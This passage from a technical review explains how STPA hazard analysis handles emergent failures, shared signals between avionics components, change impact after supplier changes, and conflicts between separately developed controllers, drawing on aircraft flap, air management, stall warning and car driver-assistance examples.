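Suppose Autobrake does not brake after landing because it received no indication of touchdown and its process model still has the aircraft in the air. Leveson and Thomas treat this scenario as unfinished, since an engineer can't prevent the problem without knowing why the indication did not arrive. The wheels might have skimmed over water and turned too slowly, a filter that smooths the wheel speed signal might have delayed it, or a crosswind landing might have produced conflicting signals about whether the aircraft was on the ground. A broken sensor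 could also be the reason, and it is the only one of these four causes that is a fault.

Leveson and Thomas's prompts can be sorted by whether they involve a fault, if a fault means a departure from specification. Leveson and Thomas do not sort them this way, but most of the examples below are theirs.

| Kind of cause | Example with a fault | Example without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of the controller | The control unit loses power | None |
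| Inadequate control algorithm | Programmers implement a rule incorrectly | The specified rule assumes that an earlier Brake command worked |
| Unsafe command from another controller | A broken cockpit switch turns the control unit off | The crew turns the unit off, as their procedure allows, while they still need it |
| Inadequate process model | A wheel speed sensor breaks | A filter delays the wheel speed signal |
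| Problem between controller and brakes | A wiring error blocks the Brake command | The brake actuator meets its specification but is too slow for the runway |
| Problem in the controlled process | A hydraulic leak reduces the pressure | The brakes work, but the wheels slide on a wet runway |

Every kind of cause except a breakdown of the controller can occur without a fault. An analyst who follows the prompts will therefore repeatedly have reason to consider cases without a fault, though this does not show how common they are.

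A delay between a command and its effect can be fatal. Leveson and Thomas describe such an accident without mentioning any broken part. A maintenance worker on a military aircraft engaged a mechanical lock to keep the bomb bay door from closing on him. While the lock was engaged, people in the cockpit gave the command to close the door. When the worker released the lock several hours later, the door closed and killed him.

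Analysts have to work out the scenarios from the prompts themselves. Leveson and Thomas warn that their most detailed set of prompts is almost surely incomplete, and recommend that experts on the system take part. They describe an analysis of an automated manufacturing process by a team of eight, drawn mostly from integration, engineering, operations and maintenance. The analysis took three weeks and about 300 person-hours, mostly in one-on-one meetings between an expert and a student who knew STPA. A similar team for a shared platform would need people from each supplier, who may be reluctant to discuss how their products work internally.

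### Correct decisions from a wrong process model

STPA accounts for accidents without a fault most clearly through the process model. A controller can follow its specification exactly and still give an unsafe command because its process model is wrong, out of date or incomplete.

In the wheel-brake example, the process model can be wrong even when the sensors are accurate. The crew arms Autobrake and lands. The wheels begin to skid, and the anti-skid function pulses the brakes. The wheel speed briefly drops to zero, and the sensor reports this correctly. Autobrake's process model then registers the aircraft as stopped while it is still moving along the runway, so Autobrake does not give the Brake command. An analyst who identified this scenario could require Autobrake to check a second source, such as the inertial reference unit, before treating the aircraft as stopped.

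Leveson gives an example of an out-of-date process model in a fictional missile defence system. A fire control computer sends commands to a launch station, which operators can connect either to simulators for a test or to live interceptors. The station reports any change of connection, but the report takes a short time to arrive. Until it does, the computer could send a command meant for a test that allows the live station to accept launch orders. Both components would be working, and the report would be accurate when it came. Testing either component alone would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

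An incomplete process model contributed to an incident involving US Navy aircraft. According to Leveson and Thomas, a pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the weapons software to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly positioned. An antenna was between the dummy missile and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody knew that it could do this. The pilot knew which missile they had selected, but their mental model (the usual name for a person's process model) did not include the substitution. To find this scenario beforehand, an analyst would have had to ask what the software might do with the pilot's command and find someone who knew.

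### Where the feedback comes from

In the wheel-brake diagram, wheel speed reaches the control unit as feedback from the wheels. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to label an arrow with the information it carries, such as "wheel speed", rather than the medium, such as "shared bus". This keeps the diagram readable and lets analysts begin before anyone has designed the network.

On a shared platform, several components may produce the feedback that arrow represents. One component could read the wheel sensors, another could filter the readings, and a third could combine them with weight on wheels into an "aircraft on ground" signal for the brakes, the thrust reversers and the spoilers. Suppose the supplier of the third component tightens the conditions for the signal so that the reversers can't deploy in the air. After a landing on a wet runway, the signal might then turn true too late for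 the brakes, even though the diagram would still show Autobrake receiving the feedback it needs.

Analysts can include some of this in STPA. A control structure may contain information that is neither a command nor feedback, including messages between controllers at the same level. One of the prompts in the fourth step is that a controller may misinterpret what a signal represents. An experienced analyst could use this prompt to find the problem with the "flaps extended" signal, whose meaning differed between the component that sent it and those that used it.

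But the four steps offer little guidance on tracing a signal back through the components that produce and transform it, or on finding every other component that uses it. They also do not show which loss scenarios an analyst should reopen when a supplier changes how it computes a signal. Leveson and Thomas discuss the flaps signal in an appendix and state that STPA can explain and solve the problem, but they do not work through the solution there. Fleming and Leveson's extension of STPA to shared data adds a procedure for analyzing such signals.

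## How is the analysis extended to components that share data?

In the four steps of STPA, an analyst examines one control loop at a time, listing the controller's commands and asking how its process model could be wrong. Fleming and Leveson keep these steps but also compare loops, because two controllers can both depend on the position of the flaps but have different definitions of "extended".

Their procedure has four parts:

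1. In the hazard analysis, the analysts apply ordinary STPA to the components on the platform.
2. In the independence analysis, they find the variables that several controllers use and check whether the controllers use them consistently.
3. In the coupling safety assessment, they look for design changes that would remove the inconsistencies.
4. In the change impact analysis, they work out which results of the hazard analysis still hold after a change.

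A design change can create a new hazard, so the fourth part may send the analysts back to the first.

### Variables that several controllers use

In ordinary STPA, a controller's process model is wrong when it does not match the controlled process. When controllers share data, their models can also fail to match each other because they define the same part of the aircraft's state differently. Fleming and Leveson therefore introduce the Global Process Model variable, which is any part of the controlled system's state that appears in several controllers' process models.

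Their diagram numbers the controllers from 1 to *n*. Controller 1 has a process model containing State 1.1, State 1.2 and so on, while Controller 2 has State 2.1, State 2.2 and so on. State 1.2, State 2.2 and State *n*.2 all refer to the same thing in the world, such as the aircraft's altitude. If *M*ᵢ is the set of states in controller *i*'s process model, their verbal definition of the Global Process Model *G* amounts to

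*G* = { *x* : *x* is in both *M*ᵢ and *M*ⱼ for some *i* ≠ *j* }.

Each variable has a short list of possible values. "Unknown" is on every list, so the analyst has to consider what the controller will do without feedback. In the paper's model of a flap controller, the other values are extended or retracted for flap position, above or below 500 feet for altitude, above or below the allowed limit for airspeed, and take-off, approach or other for flight phase.

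These variables describe the aircraft, not the messages on the network, so two components can share a variable even if neither sends the other any data. A search for direct data links, such as Vogelsang and Fuhrmann's at BMW, would miss two components whose only connection is a signal they both receive from a third.

To find the shared variables, the integrator needs to know what each component's process model contains. Suppliers would have to disclose more than an interface control document normally covers, though not their source code. They would also have to state what each variable represents in their component's model, which may be difficult for a learned component.

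### Flaps, thrust reversers and a cockpit display

Fleming and Leveson demonstrate the procedure on the functions for flap control, thrust reversal and the flight deck display. The crew commands the flaps with one lever and the reversers with another. The flaps system controller moves the flaps hydraulically, and sensors detect when they reach each detent. A function called the flaps discrete generator turns the sensor readings into the "flaps extended" signal, which goes to the thrust reverser controller and the display. The display gives the crew their feedback about the flaps but controls nothing in this model.

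The control structure also includes the platform's operating system, its partition scheduler and a health monitor. Fleming and Leveson leave these out of the analysis because they want to study the applications. They note that Suo and colleagues had already applied STPA to the operating system.

The analysis starts with six general aircraft hazards and uses two. H-2, controlled flight into terrain, includes loss of lift (H-2.1). H-4, an uncontrolled state, includes loss of lift (H-4.1) and structural damage to the flaps (H-4.2). The analysis then lists unsafe control actions for one command from the crew and one from the thrust reverser controller.

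| Type | Flight crew: extend flaps | Thrust reverser controller: thrust reverse on |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Flaps not extended during take-off or landing, so lift is insufficient | No reverse thrust on a short runway, so the aircraft overruns; or the aircraft takes longer to slow and conflicts with other runway traffic |
| Provided | Leading-edge flaps extended during thrust reversal, so exhaust hits them; or flaps extended in cruise or at excessive speed, which overloads them | Reverse thrust in flight, so the aircraft loses speed and lift; or exhaust hits the leading-edge flaps |
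| Wrong time or order | Too soon on approach, causing drag and overload; or too late, causing excess speed and a missed runway | Too soon before landing, causing loss of airspeed; or too late during the landing roll |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Flaps do not reach the desired angle | Stopped before the aircraft has slowed to the desired speed |

Exhaust on the flaps appears in both columns. The crew can cause it by extending the flaps while the reversers are on, and the controller can cause it by turning the reversers on while the flaps are out. An analyst who studied only the crew or only the controller could still find the hazard, but would miss one of these two causes.

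A full STPA would look for causes all the way around each control loop. Fleming and Leveson look only at the feedback, where the "flaps extended" signal matters. Suppose the generator's rule is that the flaps are extended once they reach detent 1. The exhaust can then hit a flap in the following way:

1. The flaps leave the up position and travel towards detent 1, which takes several seconds.
2. The sensors correctly indicate that the flaps have not reached detent 1.
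3. The generator follows its rule and sends "not extended".
4. The network delivers the message on time and in the agreed format.
5. The thrust reverser controller takes "not extended" to mean that no flap is in the way of the exhaust.
6. The crew commands reverse thrust, the controller turns the reversers on, and the exhaust hits a flap.

Every component has met its specification, so this is an emergent failure. The same problem occurs when the flaps retract, because the signal changes to "not extended" as soon as they leave detent 1, while they are still in the path of the exhaust.

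If the generator's rule instead counts the flaps as extended once they leave the up position, the display shows "extended" too early, and the crew may believe they have finished setting the flaps.

Ordinary STPA can find both scenarios. But if the two teams worked separately, the reverser engineers would ask for a signal that turns true when the flaps leave the up position, and the display engineers for one that turns true at detent 1. Each request would remove one scenario and create the other.

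### Comparing the uses of one variable

The independence analysis brings these requests together. Analysts list the Global Process Model variables, use the STPA results to see what each controller needs from them, and look for inconsistencies, especially in timing and logic. Inconsistencies can arise when engineers misunderstand how a component generates a variable, the variable updates at different rates, or controllers have conflicting responsibilities.

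For the flaps, the comparison comes down to three positions:

| Actual flap position | Thrust reverser controller needs | Flight deck display needs |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Not extended | Not extended |
| Between up and detent 1 | Extended | Not extended |
| Detent 1 or beyond | Extended | Extended |

The middle row shows the hazard. While the flaps are moving, a signal whose only values are "extended" and "not extended" will be wrong for at least one of the two receivers.

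Fleming and Leveson conclude that the thrust reverser controller and the display are indirectly coupled through the flaps variable, and that nobody could find this by analysing each application and its inputs separately. Engineers could easily assume that the two are independent, because they exchange no data. The example supports the conclusion, because the conflict appears only when an analyst compares the needs of both receivers.

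The example also contains a mismatch that the paper does not discuss. Its definitions of the signal refer to the trailing-edge flaps, at the back of the wing, but the exhaust threatens the leading-edge flaps. In one diagram, the reverser controller's process model contains "LE flaps" (leading-edge flaps). In a later diagram, the entry is just "flaps", so it looks identical to the crew's entry. The two sets of flaps do not always move together. At Johannesburg, a group of leading-edge flaps retracted by itself.

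The independence analysis depends on recognising when two entries refer to the same thing. Fleming and Leveson suggest that a search tool could find common variables in larger systems. A tool that matched names would treat two kinds of flap as one variable if both suppliers wrote "flaps", and would miss a shared variable if one supplier wrote "on ground" and another wrote "landed". The integrator would first need an agreed list of names with physical definitions.

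### From the mismatch to a requirement

In the coupling safety assessment, the analysts look for a design that satisfies both receivers. Fleming and Leveson describe three kinds of modification.

- Engineers can change how a component behaves. They could give the generator a different rule, or make the reverser controller allow for the seconds during which the flaps are moving. The manufacturer could also change the crew's procedures, though Fleming and Leveson do not consider this the most elegant solution.
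- They can change the structure, for example by giving each receiver its own generator. Fleming and Leveson comment that this would be closer to the old federated design than to integrated modular avionics.
- They can change how information travels, including its update rate, protocol, precision and message sequence. A faster update would not help with the flaps, because the signal is already correct by its own definition.

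Fleming and Leveson first try the simplest modification, a single definition. The generator reports the flaps as extended if and only if the flap surfaces are at detent 1 or beyond. This is right for the display but gives the reverser controller the wrong information while the flaps are moving. They admit that this outcome is fairly obvious, but use it to show why analysts have to check a proposed solution against every receiver. They conclude that the design needs more variables to represent the flaps, and perhaps new logic in the components that use them.

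They do not write out the final requirements, but their comparison leads to two:

- The thrust reverser controller must receive an indication that is true whenever any leading-edge flap is away from the up position.
- The flight deck display must show the flaps as extended only when the flaps on both sides have reached detent 1 or beyond.

The word "any" is necessary because one of the original definitions becomes true only when both the left and right flaps have moved out of the up position. If one flap stuck in the up position, the signal would stay false even with the other flap in the exhaust.

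Engineers could meet both requirements with two signals, or with one signal that has a third value for flaps in motion. The data word in the example has an unused code that could represent this value, but every receiver would need a rule for it.

Even with better information, it is unclear what the reverser controller should do. Keeping the reversers off while any leading-edge flap is out would protect the flaps, but crews need extended flaps to land, so this rule could take away reverse thrust when the aircraft might need it most. The table of unsafe control actions includes a failure to provide reverse thrust on a short runway. The Boeing 747 instead retracts the threatened flaps when the pilot selects reverse thrust. This avoids the conflict on landing, but it caused the problem at Johannesburg, when the command came at the wrong time. Fleming and Leveson do not resolve the question, and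 their last diagram gives the dangerous range of flap extension as "TBD" (to be determined).

### Which changes reopen which parts

To decide how much safety evidence to renew when a supplier changes a component, Fleming and Leveson propose that analysts record the assumptions behind each loss scenario and reopen the scenario when one of its assumptions no longer holds. This is a middle course between repeating the whole analysis, which would be thorough but take a lot of work, and repeating it only when the interface control document changes, which would take little work but miss a change in what a signal means.

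The analysts apply this to the new rule for generating the signal. The rule allows only one of the four definitions of "extended", so they return to the two scenarios that relied on the original assumption that the generator might use any of them.

| | Flight crew | Thrust reverser controller |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | Crew does not command the flaps to extend before they are fully at detent 1 | Controller does not turn the reversers off while leading-edge flaps are partly extended |
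| Cause | Signal turns true when a flap leaves the up position | Signal turns true only at detent 1 |
| Assumption | Generator may use any of the four definitions | Generator may use any of the four definitions |
| After the change | Cause removed, no reanalysis | Scenario remains |

The analysts do not have to re-examine unsafe control actions unrelated to the flaps signal, such as applying reverse thrust in flight because of a wrong altitude, so the method could reduce recertification work.

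The procedure would also handle the late change that defeated the rule about interface documents, in which the flap supplier computes the signal from the lever instead of from the flaps. The record would contain the assumption that the signal depends on the flap surfaces. The change breaks that assumption, so the analysts would reopen both receivers' scenarios and find that after a hydraulic failure the display could show "extended" with the flaps still up. The crew's scenario, which the previous change had eliminated, would return with a new cause. Analysts therefore need to keep eliminated scenarios on file, along with the design decision that eliminated each one.

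Fleming and Leveson say that a change to the control structure, to a controller's behaviour or to the components themselves could produce new unsafe control actions or new causes. They offer only brief ideas about how to limit the reanalysis, but their procedure suggests where to look first:

| Change | Example | What the analysts reopen |
|---|---|---|
| A component computes a shared variable differently | The flap supplier uses lever position | Loss scenarios of every controller that uses the variable |
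| A controller uses a variable differently | The reverser controller allows for moving flaps | That controller's unsafe control actions and scenarios, and its column in the comparison |
| Information travels differently | The flaps signal updates less often | Scenarios that involve late or missing feedback |
| Designers add a controller, actuator or feedback path | A new application uses flap position | The control structure, the new unsafe control actions and the list of shared variables |

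Fleming and Leveson acknowledge that the savings depend on the quality of the original analysis. If nobody recorded that the reverser controller needs to know when a flap starts to move, a change to that timing will not prompt anyone to reopen the analysis. Fleming and Leveson give no figures for the work saved. Supporters of fault-based methods claim similar savings. *A combination method for integrated modular avionics safety analysis* (2022) pairs a technique for tracing how faults spread with a language for modelling system architecture, and says this could reduce the rework after a design change. That would help with faults, but an engineer who traces only faults would have no reason to reopen the flaps example.

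Regulators also have to accept a partial reanalysis. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on an FAA-sponsored project in which specialists from the FAA, NASA and three other aviation bodies tried STPA on real systems. The specialists were concerned about increasingly integrated aircraft and losses that occur without any failures, and they recommended making STPA part of safety assessment. But the FAA did not yet have guidance for companies preparing STPA-based submissions, or specific enough criteria for its staff to review them. The specialists also thought companies had little incentive to tell regulators about concerns that only a new method had raised.

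Industry standards are moving slowly in this direction. A committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, has drafted a document on using STPA alongside the usual safety processes for civil aircraft. Thomas (2025) reports in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* that 48 members voted to approve the draft and 32 did not. The 60% approval was 12 votes short of the required 75%. All the members who voted against the draft proposed wording they would accept, so their objections may concern the text more than the method. SAE International's *Constructing a Development Assurance Plan for Integrated Systems* (2026) covers planning for integration, including the search for areas that could lead to cascading failures or unintended behaviour.

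### The example as evidence

Fleming and Leveson show that an analyst can follow their procedure from a control structure to two incompatible uses of a signal, and then to a reason for changing the design. They do not measure how often the procedure finds such problems. They worked through three functions by hand, and Bartley and Lingberg had already described the example's main ambiguity in a 2008 paper. Measuring detection would require a system with several known interaction hazards, analysts who did not know what they were, and a count of the hazards the analysts missed.

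It is unclear whether the method will scale. The flap controller's process model alone has 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 combinations of values, and each could be a context for any of its three commands. Comparing the components that share a variable adds more work, since ten components make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Analysts could instead start with ten comparisons, checking each component's needs against the rule that generates the variable, and then compare components with each other only where they find a mismatch.

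Fleming and Leveson find it encouraging that engineers have used STPA on very large systems and that Thomas has automated parts of it. Both are good reasons to expect the hazard analysis to scale, but neither is a test of the independence analysis. Fleming and Leveson also suggest that their method will save work because it singles out the variables that could cause hazardous behaviour. On a platform as heavily connected as the BMW software, there could still be many of these variables.

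### An air management system at Embraer

Later studies have applied STPA to larger integrated systems. *Requirement Generation for Highly Integrated Aircraft Systems Through STPA* (Scarinci, Quilici and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot project at the manufacturer Embraer on the air management system of a generic airliner. This system uses compressed air from the engines or the auxiliary power unit to ventilate and pressurise the cabin and to keep ice off the wings. It interacts with the engines, landing gear, electrical supply, flight controls and avionics, so it is a more realistic test of integration than an example with three functions and one signal.

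One of the hazards is air flowing back into an engine, which can shut the engine down. The team traced this to some pilots starting the auxiliary power unit before landing, either as a backup or to have air conditioning ready on the ground. During the approach, the engines may be idling and producing little pressure, while the auxiliary unit produces a lot. If the air management system opens the engine's air valve before the auxiliary unit's valve has fully closed, air can flow from the auxiliary unit into the engine even if no component has failed.

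In the unsafe control action labelled UCA 206, the system ensures the correct direction of flow too late when the pressure in the ducts exceeds the engine's. The analysts used this to derive a constraint on how long reverse flow may last, then two design recommendations, then requirements that engineers could test. Under one requirement, a valve on the engine side must close to 95% of its fully closed position within 0.2 seconds when the pressure reverses. Under another, a backup valve must close within 0.1 seconds if the main one fails.

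Scarinci and colleagues say that a third requirement directly covers the scenario with the auxiliary unit. It requires the controller to close two valves at the same time, but both are on the engine side, and it does not mention the auxiliary unit's valve. Their discussion gives a better rule, under which neither source's valve may open until the other's has closed. They seem to have found the right interaction, but the printed requirement does not clearly prevent it.

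The study also found that smoke in the cabin can call for opposite responses. If smoke enters at high altitude, the pilots may need to keep the air conditioning on to filter some of it out. But the air conditioning unit can itself produce smoke when its heat exchanger loses cooling air, and then the pilots should turn it off. A pilot who assumed the wrong source could make matters worse by following a sensible rule. The team recommended a specific alert for the loss of cooling air, so that the crew would not have to work out the cause from the smoke.

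The team analysed 52 control actions, identified about 200 ways they could be unsafe, and made about 700 design recommendations. This took a couple of months, with one facilitator working full-time and specialists contributing 10% to 50% of their time. The team then compared the results with Embraer's existing documentation and found that Embraer's usual process had already identified every issue, though some much later in development.

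Finding a problem before building a prototype is valuable to a manufacturer, but the study gives no example of a hazard that the usual process had missed altogether. The participants included Embraer's specialists, pilots and mechanics, who may already have known about some of the problems. The maintenance staff, for example, contributed a case in which an empty aircraft pressurises on the ground and nobody can open the door from outside.

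The team used ordinary STPA, without a separate comparison of shared variables. One candidate for comparison was the weight-on-wheels signal, which the air management system uses to tell whether the aircraft is on the ground. Scarinci and colleagues mention that the thrust reversers depend on the same measurement. Fleming and Leveson's procedure would have required the team to ask whether both systems needed "on the ground" to mean the same thing. But the team did link every requirement back to a hazard, which would help with a change impact analysis. If a changed signal affected, say, 20 of the 200 unsafe control actions, analysts could follow those links and review only those 20.

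### Stall warning on a modular platform

Two other studies concern integrated modular avionics directly. *Safety Assessment of the Reconfigurable Integrated Modular Avionics Based on STPA* combines STPA with UPPAAL, a program for checking formal models of systems, to analyse unsafe control actions during reconfiguration, when the platform moves functions from a failed module to working ones. It covers the management of the platform, which Fleming and Leveson left out.

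*An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems* (Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi, 2026) analyses an Indian system that runs on a modular platform. The system measures the angle of attack and shakes the pilot's control column when the aircraft is close to a stall. If the pilot does not respond, it pushes the column forward. The paper compares STPA with fault tree analysis and with functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways an aircraft function can fail and rate how serious each failure would be.

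They report eight failure conditions from the functional hazard assessment, 12 minimal combinations of faults from the fault trees, and 31 unsafe control actions from STPA. They say nine of the 31 were absent from the other two analyses. This appears to be stronger evidence than Embraer's, because it suggests that STPA found hazards the usual methods had missed.

Nanda and colleagues describe two of the new hazards, but the details are less convincing. In one, the system pushes the column too late because a sensor signal keeps dropping out. In the other, the angle-of-attack value is wrong during an extreme manoeuvre and the crew gets no warning. Both start with faulty or missing sensor data, so neither is an emergent failure in the strict sense. The paper's table of functional hazard assessment results also lists the unannounced angle-of-attack error as "catastrophic", so the new part may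 be the extreme manoeuvre.

The count of 31 is also too high. The command to adjust the control surfaces appears twice, with the same three types of error each time. Several other entries describe incorrect data, not commands, and most do not give the context that would make a command unsafe. The researchers scored the three methods themselves, giving STPA 24 out of 30 and fault tree analysis 23, a difference too small to support a ranking.

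Nanda and colleagues did not compare the uses of shared variables either, although their stall warning system has an obvious one. It takes flap position as an input because the flaps affect the angle at which the wing stalls. Suppose another company's component computed flap position from the lever. After a hydraulic failure, the stall warning system would treat the flaps as extended while they were still up. It could then warn the pilots only at a higher angle of attack, which would be too late.

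## How does the analysis find conflicts between components that control the same thing?

In the flaps example, the danger came from two components interpreting a signal differently. Two components can also have accurate data, interpret it the same way, and still cause an accident because their commands conflict. The autothrottle and autopilot that disrupted each other in turbulence had this problem.

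Take two aircraft flying towards each other at the same height, each with a collision avoidance system that can command a climb:

| Aircraft A | Aircraft B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Stays level | They pass safely |
| Stays level | Climbs | They pass safely |
| Climbs | Climbs | They may collide |
| Stays level | Stays level | They collide |

Whether aircraft A should climb depends on what aircraft B does. In ordinary STPA, an analyst could include B's climb in the context, as in "A provides the Climb command when B is climbing." The resulting requirement is that A must not climb when B does. The analyst for B would likewise require that B not climb when A does. Both systems could then meet their requirements by staying level, and the aircraft would collide. Somebody has to decide which aircraft climbs, and neither analyst can do that alone.

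Ordinary STPA does not address conflicts between controllers until its last step. As Thomas teaches the method, each unsafe control action comes from a single controller. In the last step, analysts look for reasons why a command might not work as intended, and *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes "conflicting control actions" among many prompts for this. An experienced analyst could find a conflict this way, but would have to think of the other controller and its command without help from the method. Since 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have proposed three extensions of STPA that look for conflicts directly.

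### The number of combinations

An analyst could try to check every combination of commands, but the number grows quickly. For *n* components with *k* commands each, the combinations of commands from different components are

pairs = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *k*²

triples = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 × *k*³.

Ten components with three commands each have 45 × 9 = 405 pairs and 120 × 27 = 3,240 triples of commands from different components. Checking each combination in 16 contexts, as in the Autobrake example, would take 6,480 checks for the pairs and 51,840 for the triples. Timing adds more checks, because a combination can be safe in one order and dangerous in another.

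The lists of unsafe control actions are long even before analysts consider combinations. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) describes a project in which analysts identified 318 unsafe control actions for electric aircraft that take off vertically. They ranked the actions using expert judgement and simulation, and gave 110 a high priority. Ranking is sensible when engineers have limited time, but it is a poor way to decide which combinations to ignore, because a command that causes little trouble by itself can be dangerous together with another.

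Analysts can instead compare only commands that affect the same thing. If the ten components formed five pairs, and each pair controlled something separate, only 5 × 9 = 45 pairs of commands would remain. But the analysts would have to correctly identify which things are separate. If they put thrust in one group and pitch in another, they would miss the conflict between the autothrottle and the autopilot.

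### Three driver assistance features

Placke, Thomas and Suo (2015), in *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA*, propose a way to find unsafe combinations without listing all of them. They demonstrate it on three features that a carmaker might develop separately:

- **Auto Hold** keeps the brakes on after the car has stopped, so the driver can take their foot off the pedal.
- **Engine Idle Stop** turns the engine off while the car is stationary, to save fuel, and restarts it when the car needs to move.
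- **Adaptive Cruise Control** adjusts the car's speed to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Some versions can also stop the car and set off again.

Placke's master's thesis (2014), *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*, describes how analysts first list each feature's unsafe control actions, as in ordinary STPA, and then use these lists to find where the features could conflict.

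The lists can narrow the search because every unsafe control action includes a context, and another feature's command may be what creates that context. An analyst can therefore go through the unsafe control actions and ask which other commands could bring about the dangerous situation. The entries below are a constructed example, based on how such features usually work:

| Feature and command | Unsafe context | Command that could create the context |
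|---|---|---|
| Auto Hold releases the brakes | Car is on a slope and the engine is not driving the wheels | Engine Idle Stop turns the engine off |
| Engine Idle Stop turns the engine off | Car is about to pull out into traffic | Adaptive Cruise Control requests acceleration |
| Adaptive Cruise Control requests acceleration | Brakes are still on, so the car may jerk forward when they release | Auto Hold keeps the brakes on |

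The top row could lead to an accident as follows:

1. Traffic stops on an uphill road, and Adaptive Cruise Control brings the car to a halt.
2. Auto Hold keeps the brakes on.
3. The car is stationary, so Engine Idle Stop turns the engine off.
4. The vehicle ahead moves away, and Adaptive Cruise Control requests acceleration.
5. Auto Hold responds as it would to the driver pressing the accelerator, and releases the brakes.
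6. Engine Idle Stop starts the engine, but it takes a moment before the engine can drive the wheels.
7. The car rolls backwards into the vehicle behind.

Every feature follows its specification. Auto Hold's developers may have written its specification for a car whose engine keeps running at a standstill, where releasing the brakes on request is safe. Turning the engine off is also safe as long as the brakes stay on.

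All three features take part in this sequence, but the conflict involves only two. The driver could cause the same rollback by pressing the accelerator, so a change to Adaptive Cruise Control would not solve the problem. Once analysts know that a pair of commands is unsafe, they don't need to examine every triple that contains it as a new conflict.

Engineers could require Auto Hold to keep the brakes on until the engine can hold the car on the slope. Auto Hold would then need information about engine torque, which creates a new data dependence for the integrator to check. Engineers could instead require Engine Idle Stop to leave the engine running on steep hills, which would use some extra fuel. They could also add a component that chooses between competing commands while the car is running, but its developers would still need to know which commands compete.

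Some conflicts make the product worse without making it unsafe. For example, Engine Idle Stop might restart the engine whenever the driver lifts their foot from the brake pedal. Auto Hold lets drivers do that while the car is stopped, so the engine would restart at every red light and Engine Idle Stop would save hardly any fuel. Placke's method covers performance as well as safety, and the thesis reports conflicts among the three features that would have prevented them from operating successfully on the road.

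The work saved depends on how many unsafe control actions the lists contain. The three features have two commands each, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of commands from different features. If the analysts considered two states of motion, three kinds of slope, two positions of the driver's foot and two states of the traffic ahead, each pair would have 24 contexts, for a total of 288 checks. If they instead started from lists containing ten unsafe control actions, they would compare each action with the four commands of the other two features, for a total of 40 checks.

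However, those 40 checks can reveal the rollback only if somebody wrote down the unsafe context. An analyst who assumed that the engine always runs at a standstill would have no reason to include "the engine is not driving the wheels" in Auto Hold's list. The checks would miss the conflict, even though both commands that cause it are on the diagram. Placke and colleagues say their method scales to large systems with many controllers. It avoids a complete enumeration, but a demonstration on three features can't show how many conflicts it would miss with thirty.

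### Conflicts as failures of coordination

Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), focuses on the relationship between the controllers. Controllers have to coordinate when the safety of one's decisions depends on another's. Johnson's extension, STPA-Coordination, adds steps for finding how poor coordination could lead to unsafe commands. It gives analysts four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

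Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) stress in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* that coordination is different from communication. Two pilots can avoid each other without exchanging a message if both follow a rule to turn right, but they may still collide if they each announce a climb.

In the car, an analyst could use the elements to ask which feature has the authority to let the car move, whether Auto Hold is notified that the engine is off, whether it can predict when the engine will be ready, and whether "ready to move" means the same thing in both features. These questions could reveal the rollback even if nobody had listed it as an unsafe context. But the analyst would first have to recognise that Auto Hold and Engine Idle Stop need to coordinate, which may not be obvious if one supplier works on brakes and the other on fuel economy.

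Johnson applied STPA-Coordination to bringing unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and compared the results with an official functional hazard analysis. According to the thesis, STPA-Coordination gave additional insight into hazardous situations and led to further recommendations. A companion method for investigating accidents produced similar benefits when Johnson used it on a 2003 incident in the Iraq war, in which a Patriot missile battery fired on friendly forces. The unmanned aircraft comparison is more useful for design, since investigators of a past accident already know what went wrong.

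*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a Norwegian course in which trainees controlled up to three drones. Trainees switched between the roles of mission operator, who assigned tasks to the drones, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. They sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, which delayed tasks. They were also unsure whether a drone would continue its current task, and frequent alerts made them miss information.

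The researchers report breakdowns in all nine elements of coordination. However, they used STPA-Coordination because they had already observed confusion over roles and unexpected drone behaviour during the course. The study therefore shows that the method can organise known problems and turn them into changes to training and the interface, but it does not test whether analysts would have predicted them.

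Pennington and colleagues spent 54 hours modelling an STPA-Coordination analysis of a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one, in a standard systems engineering language. Each item took longer in the later steps, which they suggest was because those steps needed more creativity and knowledge of the system.

### Describing a team of controllers

The most elaborate of the three extensions is STPA-Teaming, which Andrew Kopeikin developed for people and machines that work as a team. It is based on a vocabulary for how controllers can relate to each other. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes the structure of a relationship along seven dimensions. The right-hand column applies them to Auto Hold and Engine Idle Stop.

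| Dimension | Possible values | In the car example |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | Two people, a person and a machine, or two machines | Two machines |
| Hierarchy | Supervisor and subordinate, peers, or a mixture | Peers |
| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected | Both on the vehicle's network |
| Information exchange | Messages, observation, or neither, so that each has to predict the other | No message about whether the engine is ready |
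| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc | Prescribed |
| Origin | Designed together, or meeting for the first time in the field | Designed separately, combined before sale |
| Intent | Cooperative, mixed or adversarial | Cooperative |

Separately developed components do not fit neatly into either category of origin. Unlike two aircraft that meet by chance, they can be studied together by the integrator before sale, but their developers may have known little about each other. A feature added by a software update is more like a chance meeting in the field, especially if its supplier tested it on a different combination of components.

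Kopeikin and colleagues also define nine dynamics, which are ways in which controllers work together or in which their relationship changes. The examples of what could go wrong are illustrative:

| Dynamic | Meaning | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
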